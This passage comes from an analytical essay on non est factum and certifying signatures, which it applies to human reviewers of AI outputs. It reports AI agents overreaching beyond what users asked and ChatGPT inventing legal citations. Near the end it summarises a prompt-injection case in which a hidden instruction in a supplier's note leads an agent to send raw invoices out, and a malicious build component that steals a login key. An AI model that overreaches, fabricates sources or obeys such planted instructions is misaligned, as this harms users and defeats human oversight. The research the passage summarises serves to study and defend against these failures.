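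Connell objects that the second premise concerns strangers, whereas many enforcers are the other party to the contract. The Anglia was a stranger. Neither Lee nor the nephew was its agent, and Lee told his lie before the Anglia lent anything. A firm of solicitors had drawn up the deed for Lee to give him the best chance of a building society loan. Cullen, Marvco and Theresia Exner's bank, by contrast, were enforcing documents made in their own favour.

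### Enforcers who supplied the document

Connell thinks a contracting party deserves more protection than a stranger who comes across the document later, for two reasons. The party has given or promised the signer something in exchange, and has accepted the same risk as the signer, that a judge will hold it to terms it did not intend. It also has a different legal claim, which can include damages for the loss of the bargain.

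The law can fairly expect more of the other party to the contract for two other reasons. That party dealt with the signer before the signature, so it had at least a brief chance to notice that something was wrong. It also wrote the document, or at least chose to put it forward, which gave it some control over what the signer thought the document was. Connell suggests that if a contract is so needlessly confusing that the signer has to ask someone else to explain it, the party that wrote it arguably bears some of the responsibility when the explanation is wrong. If the contract was clear, the party that wrote it perhaps shouldn't suffer for someone else's bad explanation.

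One could rewrite the compromise to protect contracting parties instead of strangers. Connell replies that nobody has explained why the right balance should then fall at exactly the same point.

Judges have not been consistent about this. Mason describes a Hong Kong case, *Kincheng Banking Corp v Kao Yu Kuei* (1986), in which a guarantor argued that the bank's officer had explained the guarantee in Cantonese, which the guarantor did not understand. The appeal judges held him to the guarantee. One of them said that anyone who signs a document in a language they do not understand is necessarily negligent, unless somebody has actively misled them about what it is. Although the bank had supplied the document and, on the guarantor's account, the explanation he could not understand, he still had the burden of showing that he had thought the document was something else.

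A Manitoba judge gave more weight to the conduct of the party relying on the document in a case summarised in Alexi's *Ayotte v Demery 2007 MBQB 66*. After finishing his work and being paid, a home inspector asked the customer to sign what he described as an authorisation for the inspection. She signed without reading it, and it contained several new terms. The judge thought she had been careless but that the inspector was also at fault, and refused to rule out non est factum without a full hearing.

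### The practice of contracting

In a 2009 essay that Connell quotes at length, Chen-Wishart tried to explain the plea from within contract law. People value contracts because they can make binding arrangements of their own choosing, but this works only if others can rely on what a person appears to have agreed to. Anyone who carelessly gives a false appearance of agreement damages the practice of contracting, so the law binds them to protect everyone who uses contracts, even though they did not take on that particular obligation voluntarily.

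For the same reason, she argues, judges normally consider how the signer's conduct would look to an observer. In non est factum they make an exception and take the signer's own point of view. Holding someone to a transaction that they were fundamentally and reasonably mistaken about would defeat the purpose of a practice that exists to let people make choices. A club's rules can bind people who haven't agreed to every one of them, she writes, but "you must at least have joined the right club".

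Connell agrees that Chen-Wishart's account explains why the mistake must be fundamental, why the signer must have taken care, and why the contract is void. It does not explain why somebody else must have misled the signer, or why incapacity and trickery matter. A person who misreads a document without being misled may make just as fundamental a mistake. Another weakness is that Chen-Wishart uses the good of the practice to justify both the general rule and the exception. To say where the rule should stop and the exception begin, she would need to know how much less willing people would be to rely on signatures if the exception were wider.

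### The objective test

Connell's alternative needs no exception. He derives the plea from *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a dispute about oats that the buyer believed were old and the seller knew were new. According to the headnote in ICLR's *Smith v. Hughes*, a buyer cannot escape a contract merely because the seller let him deceive himself.

Mr Justice Blackburn said that when the parties have different terms in mind, there is no contract unless one of them has behaved in such a way that a reasonable person would believe he was agreeing to the other's terms, and the other has entered into the contract on that belief. The first party is then bound by those terms, whatever he really intended.

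Connell turns this into four questions by asking what the signer and the enforcer each thought the terms were, and what a reasonable person in each position would have thought. In the table, X stands for the terms the signer had in mind and Y for the terms in the document, which are the ones the enforcer had in mind.

| Situation | Signer | Reasonable person in signer's position | Enforcer | Reasonable person in enforcer's position | Result |
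|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer reasonably led to believe in Y | X | Y | Y | Y | Contract on terms Y |
| Both unreasonable | X | Not X | Y | Not Y | No contract |
| Both reasonable | X | X | Y | Y | No contract |

A careless signer is in the first row, because a reasonable person in their position would have found out what the document was. A careful signer who cannot read is in the last row, because they reasonably believed the explanation they were given, and the enforcer reasonably took the signature at face value. Neither has the better claim, so there is no contract. Connell also explains the rule that small mistakes don't count. Someone who relies on an explanation can reasonably expect to get only the gist, so they are still bound if a detail is wrong.

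The test answers Côté's question about the busy man who posts a draft contract by mistake. If the recipient reasonably takes the draft as agreement and enters into the contract, Blackburn's conditions are met, even if the recipient hasn't lost anything yet. Côté called this a windfall. Connell's reasoning suggests that the rule works both ways, since the busy man could have held the recipient to an unread contract. The busy man would not be bound if the draft looked like it had been posted by accident.

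But Connell's explanation covers only contracts, and Mrs Gallie's deed was a conveyance. Mason points out that conveyances do not involve offer and acceptance, so ordinary contractual mistake cannot make them void. The compromise explanation still seems better for a stranger who lends money relying on a deed between two other people, as the Anglia did.

### Trickery and the enforcer's part in it

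Connell's table lists what each neighbouring doctrine requires of the enforcer. In duress, the enforcer must have applied the pressure. In undue influence, it's enough that the enforcer failed to take steps it should have taken to protect the signer. In unilateral mistake, where only one side is mistaken, the enforcer must actually have known of the mistake. In an unconscionable bargain, it must have known, or had reason to know, of the signer's disability. For non est factum, the table lists "Nil", meaning that the doctrine requires nothing of the enforcer.

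The usual statement of the plea therefore gives no reason for taking a bargain away from an enforcer who did nothing wrong. It also treats a careless signer no better when the enforcer behaved badly, a gap the Australian judges filled in Petelin's case. Connell's account avoids both problems because the last two of his four questions are about the enforcer.

Connell applies the test to trickery, which for him includes inept explanations as well as fraudulent ones. If the enforcer was responsible for the trick, knew about it or ought to have known, a reasonable person in its position would not have expected a contract on the written terms, so no such contract exists. If the enforcer had nothing to do with the trick, he thinks a signer of full capacity should be bound. This would change the reasoning in *Marvco*, because the Harrises would have lost to an innocent lender even if they had been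 careful.

Connell's argument looks weakest when an able adult takes every reasonable precaution and is still deceived by a very good liar. That signer seems to belong in the last row of the table, alongside the careful person who cannot read, because both believed what a reasonable person in their position would have believed. Connell answers that the tricked signer is "not as innocent as the enforcer", who has a strong moral and legal claim to the contract. But an enforcer has the same claim against the person who cannot read, and Connell excuses that signer. He relies on incapacity to show that the two sides had different information, but a skilful lie can also leave them with different information.

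### The cheaper precaution

The Supreme Court of Canada gave a simpler reason in *Marvco*. As Anggadol (2024) summarises it in *Non est factum*, when a third person's fraud has harmed two innocent parties, the loss should fall on the one who could have avoided it by taking reasonable care. Economists would add that often both could have. Marvco, for example, could have asked the Harrises what they thought they were signing. Economists therefore ask which party could have prevented the loss most cheaply, and call that party the *least-cost avoider*. People take more care when they will have to pay for a mistake, so if the loss falls on the party whose care costs least, fewer mistakes happen and less money is spent preventing them.

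Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, applies this to contracts that an agent makes by mistake, where the agent cannot pay and the loss must fall on either the principal or the outsider who dealt with the agent. Suppose the principal spends *p* on care and the outsider spends *t*, the chance of a mistake is *f*(*p*, *t*), and a mistake costs *X*. Leaving aside the cost of the agent, the total to keep as low as possible is

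*f*(*p*, *t*)*X* + *p* + *t*.

The principal and the outsider should each keep adding precautions until another pound spent on care saves only a pound of expected loss. The principal can choose, pay and supervise the agent. The outsider has fewer options but is there when the contract is made, and can spot a gross error or check with the principal. Rasmusen asks who has control over the agent, and notes that both sides usually have some. He thinks it a mistake to ask which side the agent benefits, because a cheaper way of doing business benefits both through the price.

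The same reasoning applies to signatures. A signer can normally read a document, or ask someone independent about it, with little effort, as Mrs Gallie could have done by waiting for her new spectacles. A lender would have to interview everyone whose signature appears in its files to learn as much. The carelessness exclusion therefore roughly identifies the least-cost avoider without making judges estimate how much effort each party's precautions would take.

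The careless signer is the wrong person to bear the loss when the party enforcing the contract caused the mistake or could easily have corrected it. Rasmusen describes an American case from 1871 in which an insurance company's agent filled in a customer's form. The customer said he did not know how old his mother-in-law was when she died, and the agent put down a false answer. The company tried to cancel the policy, arguing that its agent had been acting for the customer in completing the form. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Miller reasoned that insurers could no longer disown their agents' actions in this way because they now sent agents out to find customers instead of waiting for customers to come to them.

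Taking care may also not help the signer, because reading a document they cannot follow takes time without making a mistake less likely. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that the cost of reading a contract matters as much as the cost of writing it. The party that writes the contract has some control over both, and may not want to make reading easier. Zacks, in an article on how contracts are prepared, observes that the drafting party has information and control that the other side lacks, and can use a standard form to favour itself without the other side noticing or resisting. A signer who cannot follow the document can still refuse to sign. That precaution always works, but the signer loses whatever the transaction was worth to them.

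Sometimes the person who could most easily have taken precautions is neither the signer nor the enforcer. Michael Steed could have told his mother about the power of attorney in one telephone call. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1917 that a man who selects another to act for him has "vouched to some extent for his reliability". Scott's reasoning against Steed was similar.

One objection to the economic explanation is that a party that never bears the loss has little reason to take care, even when its precautions would be worthwhile. The Australian scholar Whincop, whose proposals on company agents Rasmusen lists, would let judges divide the loss where both sides ought to take precautions. Rasmusen says this is the only one of the proposals that doesn't fit the least-cost principle well. Another objection is about fairness. Rasmusen can say that an efficient rule benefits both sides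 because they share the gain through the price they agree. But Mrs Gallie and the Anglia never agreed a price with each other, so it's hard to see what she received in return for bearing the risk.

### The facts each explanation depends on

| Explanation | Facts about the signer | Facts about the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | What they believed the document was | None |
| Compromise | How large the mistake was, and whether they took care | Whether it relied on the document innocently |
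| Practice of contracting | Whether the mistake was fundamental, and reasonable in their circumstances | Whether it reasonably relied on the appearance of agreement |
| Objective test | What a reasonable person in their position would have understood | What it knew or should have known, and whether it was responsible for the mistake |
| Least-cost avoider | What care would have cost them, and how far it would have reduced the risk | The same |

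Every explanation except the first can accommodate a ruling against a careless signer and for an innocent enforcer. The first would release anyone who was sufficiently mistaken. The explanations disagree more when the signer is an able adult who took care, a stranger told the lie, and the enforcer is an innocent party to the contract. The signer escapes liability under the consent and compromise explanations, and probably under Chen-Wishart's, but not under Connell's. Under the economic explanation, a judge would need to know whether one more question from the signer or the enforcer would have exposed the lie, and how much time or money asking it would have taken.

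## Signatures that certify: lawyers, directors and engineers

Harriet L'Estrange's signature bound her to the terms of an order form for a cigarette machine, but she was not vouching for anything. A manager who initials an invoice authorises a payment without personally owing the supplier anything. An engineer who seals a drawing tells the builder and the public that the design is sound. The seal is a *certifying signature*, with which a person vouches for the quality or truth of work rather than agreeing to be bound by terms.

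One signature can do several of these things. Company directors who approve the annual accounts authorise their publication and declare that the accounts give a true and fair view of the company's finances. When Michael Steed's mother signed the transfer of his house, she both authorised it and bound him to it.

People who review AI outputs rarely agree to be bound by terms. In the insurance example, the reviewer's click authorises the refusal letter. The click also certifies the refusal if the insurer has asked the reviewer to confirm that the decision is correct, or has told claimants that a person checks every decision. The law on certifying signatures may therefore be a better model for AI approval than non est factum.

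A signature on a contract binds even someone who signed without knowing the terms, but a certifying signature is useful only if the reader can be confident that the signer had good reason to believe what they certified.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The lawyer's belief must rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so good faith is no defence. Lawyers cannot delegate this duty, and a lawyer who relies blindly on a colleague breaks the rule.

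Five lawyers broke this rule in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas. Their client, Lexos, accused Overstock of infringing its patents on changing the appearance of a cursor, and Overstock asked the judge to exclude Lexos's expert witness. One of the five, who had over thirty years' experience, drafted the reply while his mother and aunt were dying. He twice asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, once by telling it to write the order a judge would write in his client's favour. He didn't check the results, which included a case that does not exist and many invented quotations, and he didn't tell the four colleagues who also signed the reply that he had used ChatGPT.

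| Signer | What they did before signing | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting lawyer | Used ChatGPT and did not check what it produced | $5,000 |
| Lead lawyer | Did not read the document | $3,000 |
| Senior colleague | Did not read the document, and was on holiday abroad when it was filed | $3,000 |
| Local lawyer | Read the document but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| Junior lawyer | Made small edits, as his seniors expected | None |

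The two who had read nothing pointed out that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect an outside colleague of using it. Judge Julie Robinson answered that they could simply have avoided the risk, because "they did not have to sign the documents". She thought the junior lawyer's superiors had put him in an untenable position, but he had still signed without a reasonable inquiry, so he had broken the rule like the others. She gave him only the public admonishment that all five received, and ordered the head of his firm to introduce proper checks.

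Robinson faulted the drafting lawyer for using a tool he did not understand and failing to check its output, not for using AI as such. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) describes a case in which a federal court in Tacoma took a similar view in July 2026. A lawyer had filed dozens of inaccurate citations, and the court did not accept ignorance of how the technology worked as an excuse.

Rule 11 is a poor guide to who should bear a loss, because its sanctions are meant to deter and cannot exceed what deterrence requires. Robinson had raised the matter herself, so she could not order the lawyers to pay Overstock's legal fees. Lexos also suffered, although according to the drafting lawyer it knew nothing about the AI. Robinson allowed it to refile the brief only with the false material removed, and just three of its case citations remained. It is also unclear whether the sanctions deter. Fines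 in most of the similar cases she reviewed ranged from $500 to $31,000, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, has said that the problem of invented citations "shows no sign of abating".

Judges sometimes sanction lawyers who did not sign the document at issue. Robinson cited a 2025 Oklahoma case in which a lawyer of record who had not signed was fined $2,000, twice as much as one who had signed without reviewing the document. Thomas Wilkinson, a lawyer interviewed by the ABA Journal, thinks judges should sanction only those who signed, at least where the non-signing lawyer made no inaccurate statement to the court.

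### When the client has signed too

English lawyers take on a similar duty when they put material before a court. Sharp (2025), in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, explained that lawyers who use AI for legal research, or rely on someone else who has, must check the results against an authoritative source. She compared this to relying on a trainee's work.

In the first, a barrister still in training had cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI. Sharp's court referred her and the supervising solicitor to their regulators, but cleared the paralegal who had sent the other side an evasive letter about the citations. The barrister had drafted the letter and the solicitor had approved it. Internal emails showed that the paralegal had referred every question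 to one of them and done as she was told.

The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank and a related company. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done research with publicly available AI tools and other online sources. He put the results in his witness statement, and his solicitor relied on the same research in another. The court received 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist, and one of the fakes was attributed to the judge hearing the application. Al-Haroun said that he, not his solicitor, was to blame. Sharp accepted that neither man had meant to mislead, but said that the client's errors did not relieve his lawyers of responsibility. She referred the solicitor to his regulator.

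The client and the solicitor had both vouched for false citations, and only the solicitor faced discipline. But the court was using its power to supervise lawyers, so it did not have to decide what consequences a careless client should face.

The decision in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) separated the two more sharply, on easier facts. An insolvency judge had asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program produced the text of a rule that does not exist, along with a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The junior solicitor did not check it or tell anyone senior that AI was involved. About an hour after receiving the draft letter, a partner replied that it looked "good to go". A senior associate then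 gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it.

Mullen discovered the error by looking up the rule. He called the client, who had made a witness statement supporting the application, "blameless". No AI had been used on that statement, so the client had not vouched for anything false. The Law Gazette reports that the judge meant his ruling as a public admonishment of the firm and its senior lawyers. According to SCC Online's *Verify Before You File*, he accepted that they had worked under pressure but did not think this excused the failure to check.

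Clients who take part in the fault can lose their claims. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case where evidence suggested that one client had helped generate fake citations. The judge fined the lead lawyer and permanently dismissed the clients' claims.

Sometimes the person named on a document has not signed it. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (Charman, 2025), an application cited two fictitious cases above a statement of truth in a solicitor's name. The solicitor gave evidence that an administrator had drafted the application with an AI feature in the firm's legal software, signed the statement and filed it without his knowledge (Legal Futures, *Law firm that cited fake AI-generated cases to pay wasted costs*). On that account, the document was not his in the oldest sense of non est factum. The judge declined to refer him to the regulator (Solicitor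 News, *Judge blames firm management, not solicitor, for filing fake AI cases*) and ordered the firm to pay the wasted costs.

Officials have since made one certificate more specific. Lawyers who apply for judicial review in the tribunal that hears immigration cases in the United Kingdom must now sign a statement that the authorities they cite exist, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations*. Any lawyer can check that in a few minutes. Nearly all the errors in these cases were as easy to check, so the cases show how judges treat people who could have checked and didn't, but they are much weaker evidence of how judges would treat a reviewer who has no means of checking.

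### Directors who approved accounts they had not understood

Company directors are more like that reviewer, because they must approve financial statements that others prepared and that some directors may find difficult. In September 2007 the directors of Centro, an Australian shopping-centre group, approved accounts for its two main arms. One set classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. The other misclassified a further A$500 million. Anyone relying on the accounts would have thought the group had much longer to repay its lenders than it did.

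Middleton (2011), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey*, found that all seven directors had breached their duty of care, although he considered them honest, intelligent and conscientious. The directors could delegate the preparation of the accounts, and he did not expect "infinite knowledge or ability". But each director had to read and understand the accounts, and compare them with what they knew about the company. They could not leave this to colleagues with more financial expertise.

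The directors' lawyers argued that such a heavy duty would leave the country's boards without directors. Middleton doubted this. He said that directors are generally well paid and hold prestigious positions, so capable people would still want the job.

His judgment is less demanding than it first appears. The directors knew or should have known about the debts and guarantees, and a careful reading would easily have revealed the omissions. The accounting concepts they needed were not complicated. He therefore did not have to decide what a director should do about an error that no amount of reasonable study would reveal.

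In August 2011 he formally declared that the chairman had broken the law (Middleton, 2011, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Brian Healey*). The chief executive paid a penalty of A$30,000 and the chief financial officer was banned from managing companies for two years, but the non-executive directors paid no penalty. In 2012 investors settled their class actions for A$200 million, paid by the Centro companies and their auditor.

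### Engineers' seals

Engineers have the strictest of these rules. American states license engineers and generally let them seal a design only if they were in *responsible charge* of the work. The model law written by the national council of state licensing boards defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans not prepared under their direction and control.

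The Society has also said that an engineer who took no part in developing a design does not exercise responsible charge by reviewing the finished drawings. A lawyer may sign a brief that anyone has drafted, provided the lawyer checks it properly, but an engineer who signs drawings for a bridge someone else designed breaks the rules even if the check was thorough. This is because finished drawings don't show which alternatives the designer rejected or what the designer assumed about the soil, so a reviewer may not be able to tell what is missing.

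The Society's ethics board has not ruled out sealing designs produced by AI, although this requirement seems to. In a case the board published in 2024, an engineer used AI to draft a report and produce design documents for changes to groundwater infrastructure. He reviewed the report thoroughly but the designs only briefly. The client then found that some dimensions did not line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board accepted that engineers may use such tools, but concluded that this engineer had not kept responsible charge of the designs, giving more weight to the quality of his involvement than to who or what had drawn them.

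Engineers can lose their licences under these rules. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings and left much of the work to a project engineer, Daniel Duncan. Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences. Gillum argued that he was entitled to rely on Duncan, but in 1988 a state appeal court upheld the discipline because Missouri law made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for them.

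### Ten thousand signatures a month

The worst known failure of certifying signatures involved mortgage company staff rather than lawyers, directors or engineers. In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn written statement. An employee swears to personal knowledge of the loan records, and a notary certifies that the employee signed in the notary's presence. In 2010 it emerged that staff at several large mortgage companies had been signing affidavits in bulk without knowing whether they were true, often with no notary present. Newspapers called this *robo-signing*.

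Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one for every minute of the working day. He said that he knew little of what was in the affidavits he signed beyond the borrower's name and the figures, and that he did not check whether the exhibits were attached. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank estimated that she signed 750 documents a week and spent no more than 30 seconds on each. The insurance reviewer has 84 seconds for each claim, which is more time than either of them had for each document.

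Institutions paid nearly all the money. In the Maine case that exposed Stephan's practice, the judge found that his affidavit had been made in bad faith and ordered Fannie Mae, the mortgage company bringing the claim, to pay some of the homeowner's legal costs. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion. Most of that was relief on existing loans, and people who had already lost their homes received about $1,480 each.

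One person did go to prison. Lorraine Brown, who ran the mortgage document company DocX, received a five-year sentence in 2013. She had organised the forgery of signatures on more than a million documents by staff who mostly signed whatever name they were told to.

Many of the borrowers really had fallen behind, and lenders often replaced the affidavits and continued the foreclosures. Bank of America alone said it would resubmit affidavits in 102,000 cases. A claim may be true even when the certificate supporting it is worthless, but borrowers who had been wrongly accused lost the check that would have identified them.

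### When not understanding is a reason to refuse

Patrick Ford kept his home because he could not understand the mortgage he had signed. The same inability counts against a person who certifies work, because they are supposed to withhold their signature if they can't find out whether the work is sound. An engineer who seals a calculation they cannot follow is at fault as soon as they seal it, even if the calculation turns out to be correct. Petelin took enough care by relying on what the buyer's agent told him, but Centro's directors could not simply rely on their finance staff.

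The rules for engineers and directors seem to fit AI approval better than non est factum does. The insurance reviewer knows the document is a refusal letter, and nobody has misled them about that, but they cannot tell whether it is right. Non est factum does not help a person in that position, while the rules for engineers and directors clearly prohibit signing.

Unlike non est factum, certifying regimes also treat the signer's fault separately from what happens to the document. Robinson could find that five people had broken the same rule and fine them different amounts, then decide separately what to do with the brief. But none of these regimes was designed mainly to compensate people harmed, so they leave open what a patient or claimant could recover after a careless approval.

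But these signers chose a profession that trained them, and people paid them for their judgment. Middleton relied on directors' pay and prestige when he rejected the argument about empty boardrooms, and Robinson's remark that the lawyers did not have to sign referred to the lead lawyer and a senior colleague. Neither point is a strong reason to hold a claims handler with a daily quota liable. In these cases, judges have been lenient with people who had little power. The junior lawyer in Kansas paid no fine, and the paralegal in London was not at fault.

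But the reply does not excuse everything. Stephan did not need professional training to know that he had not checked the records he swore he knew. If an insurer's screen asks the reviewer to confirm "I have assessed this claim and the decision is correct", the reviewer knows whether that is true, and a false confirmation may mislead people who rely on it. A reviewer who clicks a button labelled only "release" has vouched for much less.

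Professionals can also refuse to sign more easily. An engineer who won't seal a drawing can point to a law that forbids it, and the same law applies to any other engineer the employer asks. But if an insurer's reviewer refuses to approve an AI output, the insurer can give the work to someone else the same day.

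## What people who approve AI outputs can and cannot check

Judges hold careless signers to their documents because they assume the signers could have found out what they were signing. Mrs Gallie could have waited for new spectacles, and Centro's directors would have found what was missing from the accounts if they had read them carefully. The insurance reviewer is like them if the reviewer could have spotted the wrongful refusal, but a sign-off doesn't record whether that was possible.

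A reviewer who approves a bad draft may have been able to check it but not bothered, or may have lacked the time, the information that would have revealed the error, or the expertise to recognise it. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the insurer's records look the same in every case. To tell them apart, someone has to plant known errors among the drafts, count how many the reviewers catch, and then vary the reviewers' time, information and expertise one at a time.

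| Why the reviewer missed the error | Change that should make reviewers catch more |
|---|---|
| Could have checked and did not | A stronger reason to check, such as a bonus or a penalty |
| Had no time | A lower quota, with the same screen and the same staff |
| Lacked the information | A screen that shows the relevant evidence |
| Lacked the expertise | A better-trained reviewer with the same screen and quota |

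The deployer sets the quota and chooses the staff, and the developer often designs the screen. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly traces some causes of poor oversight to the developer's design and others to the deployer's organisation.

### Requests that people approve without looking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until recently, it normally asked permission for each risky step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to reject something they have read.

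Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with such a command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each command blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check would have allowed.

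Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The drop may reflect *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention as they review more requests. It may also reflect differences between testers, because each one saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

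Anthropic published these figures while justifying its plan to make the automated check the default for most subscribers. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own files. The pattern was similar in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, against 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

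The automated check isn't reliable enough to replace a careful person everywhere. Anthropic reported in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Most of the testers missed the command, though they probably could have caught it, since they were professionals and it was on the screen. To be sure, Anthropic would need to show similar testers the same commands, give them no other work to do, and ask which commands were dangerous. If they still missed most of the dangerous ones, the problem would be a lack of expertise.

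In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The screen described each action in plain language.

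One group had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40%) and spent about eight seconds on each decision. For a second group, an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. This group approved 142 of 308 overreaching actions (46%). A third group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly telling the assistant to ask first, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions it asked about (67%). People in all three groups said they felt in control.

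Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, whether or not the participant wanted it. In the group that decided everything, for example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. The people who wrote rules provide better evidence of inattention. When the assistant asked them about 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said it should never take, they approved 24. A lack of information can't explain those 24 approvals, although nobody's real money or messages were at risk.

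### Looking hard in the wrong place

People can also check an output actively and still learn nothing about its error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language, to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault but passed the automatic tests that came with the task. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of the 71 faulty tasks with usable results.

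In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but much of it could not have found the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

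In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault. In five of those, they looked at the evidence but did not realise what it meant, and in four others they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. The remaining 26 account for nearly all the successes.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A reviewer who swears that they checked carefully may therefore be telling the truth and may still have missed a fault. A signer pleading non est factum has to prove care, but proof that a reviewer spent time and effort on a draft is weak evidence that they could have found its faults.

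Programming expertise seemed to help. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants also did better after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 10 of 36 faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, because their checks were better targeted, not because they checked more often. The insurance reviewer may never learn which refusals were wrong, and so might not improve in the same way.

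Vigilance may not last long, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be a fluke. A similar effect in ordinary work would be a problem for deployers, because the more reliable an AI system is, the longer its reviewers go without a reminder that it can fail.

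Dissanayake and colleagues planted all the faults themselves, and some were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed the fault 75% of the time in the billing task but only 8% of the time in another. The overall success rate of 39% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often programmers catch errors in general, because it depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

### What the screen leaves out

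A permission request can look harmless because what makes it harmful happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoices.

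Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions and should have refused half of the requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
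| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw more information on the screen approved far fewer harmful requests than those who saw only a short description. This is good evidence that many in the second group lacked information rather than care or ability. The last improvement, from reorganising the same facts, is less certain. It reduced approvals of harmful requests by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Real reviewers see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did, so they have less reason to be suspicious.

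Seeing the full log more than doubled the time people spent on each decision, so a deployer that shows reviewers more information but keeps the old quota may not leave them enough time to read it. None of the four experiments on AI agents varied how much time people had. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but dealing with a fault also takes time, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have helped people recognise the faults they missed. A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect of the insurer's quota by giving some reviewers 84 seconds for each claim and others ten minutes.

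Sometimes an approval screen can't show the fact the approver needs because nobody knows it yet. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. They describe an agent that asks to run a routine command for building a program, one component of which is malicious and secretly reads the user's login key. The command looks harmless, so an expert who studied every word of the request would still approve it. They propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen them. People report the accidents they notice, so the 290 reports can't show how often this happens.

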